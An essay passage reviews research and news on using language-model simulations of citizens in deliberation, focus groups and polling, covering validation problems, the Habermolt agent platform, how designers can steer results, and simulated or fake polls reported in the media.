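Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that a government didn't choose. Better models won't remove this obstacle to validating forecasts. For simulated deliberation, researchers could partly overcome it by publishing a forecast before a real deliberative poll begins, as Verasight did before the midterm elections, and comparing the forecast with the result. In the Shin-Kori simulations, which came after the real poll,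 all six models ended with the wrong majority. Even a good record on such polls would be only indirect evidence about the towns that would save money by never holding one.

### The advocates' case

Rountree and Gastil (2026), in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, recommend simulations as a complement to mini-publics. Their method needs only a chatbot. The user asks it for ten personas, asks which groups are missing, and has it revise the list. The chatbot then splits the personas into two groups, which discuss the values at stake and then produce five policy options with their advantages and drawbacks. In a trial with GPT-4o on mental health in schools, an agent playing a teacher asked whether parents always have a right to know that their child has seen a counsellor, a question a school board could use regardless of who raised it.

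Much of the appeal of simulated deliberation is its speed. Oregon held a citizens' assembly on recovery from COVID-19 in July and August 2020. That was quick by the usual standards, but too late to head off the early disputes over safety and liberty. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official in New Zealand who hears of a new virus and generates a simulated debate on quarantine and travel within minutes. The official edits a five-page summary and sends it to the affected communities, which respond within 72 hours. Real people still give the feedback in this plan, and the simulation provides a concrete draft for them to correct.

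Another proposal is to use simulations to train facilitators. A trainee would interrupt a simulated discussion, see how the participants respond, read their ratings afterwards, and try again with the same group. Unlike people, the simulated participants can be reset so that they don't remember the first attempt. But if the agents give way too easily, trainees would learn bad habits. The proposal therefore includes a review with an experienced facilitator, who could point this out.

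Using simulated participants to represent absent people is more contentious. Rountree and Gastil suggest adding them when a group lacks some perspective, for example in a classroom where all the students come from similar backgrounds. They limit this to low-stakes discussions and reject it as a substitute for recruiting marginalised people. Luo and colleagues object to simulating communities that had no part in designing the simulation. A community can often tell that a model has misunderstood it when technical reviewers can't, and reviewers can't settle the question with historical data if discrimination shaped the data. Inventing a homeless participant does little harm in a class where everyone treats the character as a prompt for discussion, but a council that records the character's views as those of homeless residents makes it harder for real homeless residents to be heard.

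Rountree and Gastil leave most of the evidence to later work. They ask how people should use simulations if their quality proves to be high, and suggest ways to test that quality. One is to check whether agents change their opinions as they gain knowledge, as real participants do. That test will be difficult to apply to agents whose model already had the facts. Rountree and Gastil are also inconsistent about how far simulation should go. They say that AI should not replace discussion with real people, but later suggest that local governments short of money could use simulations "in lieu of advisory minipublics".

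Others hope to study deliberation on a scale that no organiser could afford. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024) proposes calibrating a digital model on small groups and then running it with millions of virtual users. The calibration would be valuable, since few simulations have any. But it would test the model only on small groups, and the interesting results would concern effects that appear in large ones.

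### Rules for political parties

Political parties already pay for focus groups, in which six to ten people discuss a topic while researchers watch. Novelli and colleagues ask when a party may simulate one, and their answer depends mainly on its purpose. If the party wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue together, they rule out a simulated group however low the stakes. They expect agents to agree too readily, drift from their personas and suppress minority views. If the party only wants to compare messages or test them against an opponent's attack, the requirements rise with the harm that a wrong answer could do:

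| What the party will do with the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Discuss ideas internally | Personas written in a prompt, or agents built from voter data |
| Make a limited, reversible decision, such as where to send staff | Agents built from voter data, with real people helping to correct them |
| Buy advertising or target voters | Agents corrected with real people's help, and tests on real voters before launch |

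The paper illustrates this with an invented campaign in which simulated voters prefer message A, but live groups respond more strongly to message B and raise different doubts about A. The example shows how the procedure works, but it is not evidence that simulations make this kind of mistake or that live groups would catch it.

Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that human focus groups have flaws too. Confident speakers dominate them, others conform, and the volunteers tend to be people with time to spare. A party can use a simulation to vary the mix of participants or the moderator's rules and repeat the session, which may help it plan a better live group. But the simulation can't show how these particular voters influence one another, whereas a live group in which people conform at least teaches the party something about how people conform.

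The blanket ban may still be too strict. A party that reads a simulated conversation for ideas risks little if it then talks to voters. Novelli and colleagues worry that the party will skip the voters, because a simulation takes hours and a live group takes weeks. Over several campaigns, staff would get less practice at noticing when agreement is merely polite or when a silence matters. The researchers concede that parties that could never afford live groups have less to lose, and that some might gain.

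### Tools and authorities

Flechtner's *The Deliberative Deficit* distinguishes tools from "epistemic agents" by how much authority people give to a model's output. A tool extends human reasoning, and its users remain responsible for what they conclude. An epistemic agent contributes reasoning that people give weight in its own right. Flechtner's agents talked roughly as well as real participants but held much less varied views, so the paper accepts language models as tools and rejects them as autonomous deliberators. It calls this conclusion "constraining rather than prohibitive".

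The paper names Rountree and Gastil among those who assume more than the evidence supports. That criticism seems unfair to their training exercise, in which a human does the learning and an expert reviews the result, but it is fair when applied to using simulations in place of an assembly. Defenders could also reply that most of Flechtner's groups had no personas and that better designs might perform better. That is possible, but Flechtner treats good discussion, better reasoning and diverse views as necessary but not sufficient conditions, so meeting all three would still not show that a group can deliberate.

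The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the same transcript can serve as a tool or an authority. Councillors use it as a tool when they check the arguments one by one, but it becomes an authority once somebody reports that "residents" preferred weekend closure. Fluent writing makes the shift from tool to authority easier. Rountree and Gastil note that their simulated discussions lack the false starts and digressions of real speech, and *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece for campaign professionals, warns about answers that sound entirely reasonable although no voter gave them. The report of a real assembly is polished too, but a reader who doubts it can ask a member what happened.

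### Why it matters who takes part

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, would still object to letting an agent vote for the retired shopkeeper even if it could predict the shopkeeper's vote perfectly. They argue that democratic procedures are valuable partly because citizens take part in them, and that the losers need a reason to accept the result. A shopkeeper who argued for an open street and lost can at least accept that the others heard the case and outvoted it. Using an agent removes that reason, because the shopkeeper has not argued with anyone.

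Supporters of augmented democracy, Hidalgo's proposal for personal agents, can reply that most people have no direct say on most policies, and that even a citizens' assembly leaves out nearly everyone. For those people, a rough representative may be better than none. But voters can replace elected politicians, and a person needs similar control over an agent. Real residents have no control over simulated ones. Lazar and Manuali concede that experiments with such agents are worth running, though they would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to strengthen the public debate around them.

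#### The Habermas Machine

Software can also help people deliberate without taking anyone's place. In the Habermas Machine, a language model drafts a group statement from the participants' own opinions and revises it after they criticise it. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a large British study preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This isn't evidence that simulated publics work, because the opinions and the criticism came from people. Participants can also reject a draft that misrepresents them, and that safeguard is lost when a model simulates them.

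AI mediation still takes up participants' time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way tension between broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality, and explores how a mediator might ease it. A simulation seems to avoid this tension because it can include any number of agents, all equally able to deliberate at length, but no citizens take part in it.

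#### Agents that stand in for absent users

Habermolt is a public website that tries to combine the two approaches. Each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes. At set intervals, the agent looks for open discussions that it judges it has enough information to join, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed. A Condorcet method picks the winning statement. When a new statement arrives, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next update their rankings. Users can correct anything, and a weekly email shows them one recent action that may have misrepresented them.

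By May 2026 the site had 140 discussions and 159 agents. The results suggest that a right to correct an agent does little if people don't use it:

- Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion.
- Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649.
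- In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase.
- Opinions from agents with longer notes were no more distinctive.

The identical openings make it hard to believe that the agents were expressing their users' own views, although some users may have left the opinions alone because they were satisfied. Users who aren't paying attention can't object to what their agents say, and a correction changes only what the agent does next. The more discussions an agent has joined, the more old opinions its user has to find and fix by hand. The comparison with opinions that followed a topic interview is rough, because there were only 33 of them.

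### Steering the result

Whoever sets up a simulation chooses the personas, the prompt, the options and the voting rule, and each choice can change the winner. Kang's rewritten prompts and the 21 agents' high-street ballots are examples. The designer can influence the result without falsifying a ballot, and may not notice doing so.

Low and colleagues had a model write consensus statements from the same Habermolt opinions under different prompts. Asking it to be specific raised the statement's rating for practical usefulness from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5 with one judging model, and from 1.4 to 2.9 with another. The two judges also compared how well the specific statement and the ordinary one represented each agent. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the specific statement in 26% of its clear verdicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured it in 87%. A designer could therefore make the specific statement appear more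 or less representative than the ordinary one by choosing the judge.

Repeating the simulation offers another way to get a preferred answer, which Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping". If each independent run has a probability p of producing the desired result, then

chance of getting it at least once in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a simulation has a 20% chance of producing the result a faction wants, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of producing it at least once, and the faction can then report only that run. Factions can misuse human research in the same way, and Novelli and colleagues note that people in Britain's Labour Party have leaked focus-group findings selectively. But ten sets of focus groups cost a lot of money and involve many witnesses, while one person may be able to run ten simulations in an afternoon.

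Rountree and Gastil want organisers to state the software, the training data, the prompts, the number of runs and how the results will affect the decision, but they admit that commercial developers often won't describe their training data. Luo and colleagues add that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that affected communities should help choose the scenarios beforehand and be able to contest the results. Publishing the design before the first run would let outsiders repeat the simulation with other personas or another rule.

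Even an honest simulation can shift power. Luo and colleagues fear that it turns a dispute about values into a technical question, so that authority moves from accountable politicians to modelling teams. Governments have long used simulations in transport and public health, and a traffic forecast for the high street seems unobjectionable. The council can use that forecast to debate whether quieter streets are worth longer journeys, whereas a simulated vote appears to have settled the question already.

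A simulation accurate enough to help a council could also help someone manipulate its residents. Novelli and colleagues would ban parties from using simulated voters to design attacks aimed at another party's supporters, discourage people from voting, or refine disinformation. They admit these bans would need enforcement.

### Simulated opinion in public

The best-documented case is a simulated survey in which the agents had no discussion. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses. Axios had to add an editor's note saying that the figures came from Aaru, a company that simulates people, as Tangermann reports in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*. Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026), the document behind the story, puts trust at 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. It also claims that Aaru's approach,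 unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. Both figures are less than three points above 50%, and tests of other simulated surveys have found errors several times as large.

Pollsters have also used agents in ordinary polls. The Public Sentiment Institute added 114 of them to 373 real respondents, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, so nearly a quarter of the sample was simulated. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, that researchers have an established framework for strengthening a survey with simulated answers. But counting agents as extra respondents adds their errors to the results. Ipsos was more open during a British general election, when it labelled the voters in *Marginal Moments* as AI personas and warned that they could not fully replicate human decisions.

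There is less evidence that campaigns and governments use simulated publics, and it comes mostly from the companies involved. According to Key, Aaru boasts of helping to select candidates, and another firm, Prime Radiant, was building a tool to suggest topics to canvassers street by street in a British mayoral election. *The Spectator* reported that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. But Prime Radiant's co-founder sees very little interest in synthetic evidence in policy, where it lacks credibility. There seems to be no documented case of a government basing a decision on a simulated deliberation.

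Published simulations could also change the opinions they are meant to measure. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, describes to Karpas (2026) the danger of leaders asking AI what the public thinks and then reflecting the answer back to the public. Real polls can influence people too, but they begin with what people said. No one appears to have measured this effect for simulated opinion.

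The closest cases involve fabricated polls. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) describes how a fake firm called Median Strategies published invented results for two American races. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass cited one of the polls in a post as a sign of momentum, then deleted the post after the fraud came to light. In Wisconsin, the fake poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in a primary that she lost by half a point. The fraud shows how readily politicians and the media accept a convenient number from an unknown source, but it doesn't show whether the fake polls changed any votes. The poll aggregator 50+1 has decided to exclude simulated polls from its figures.
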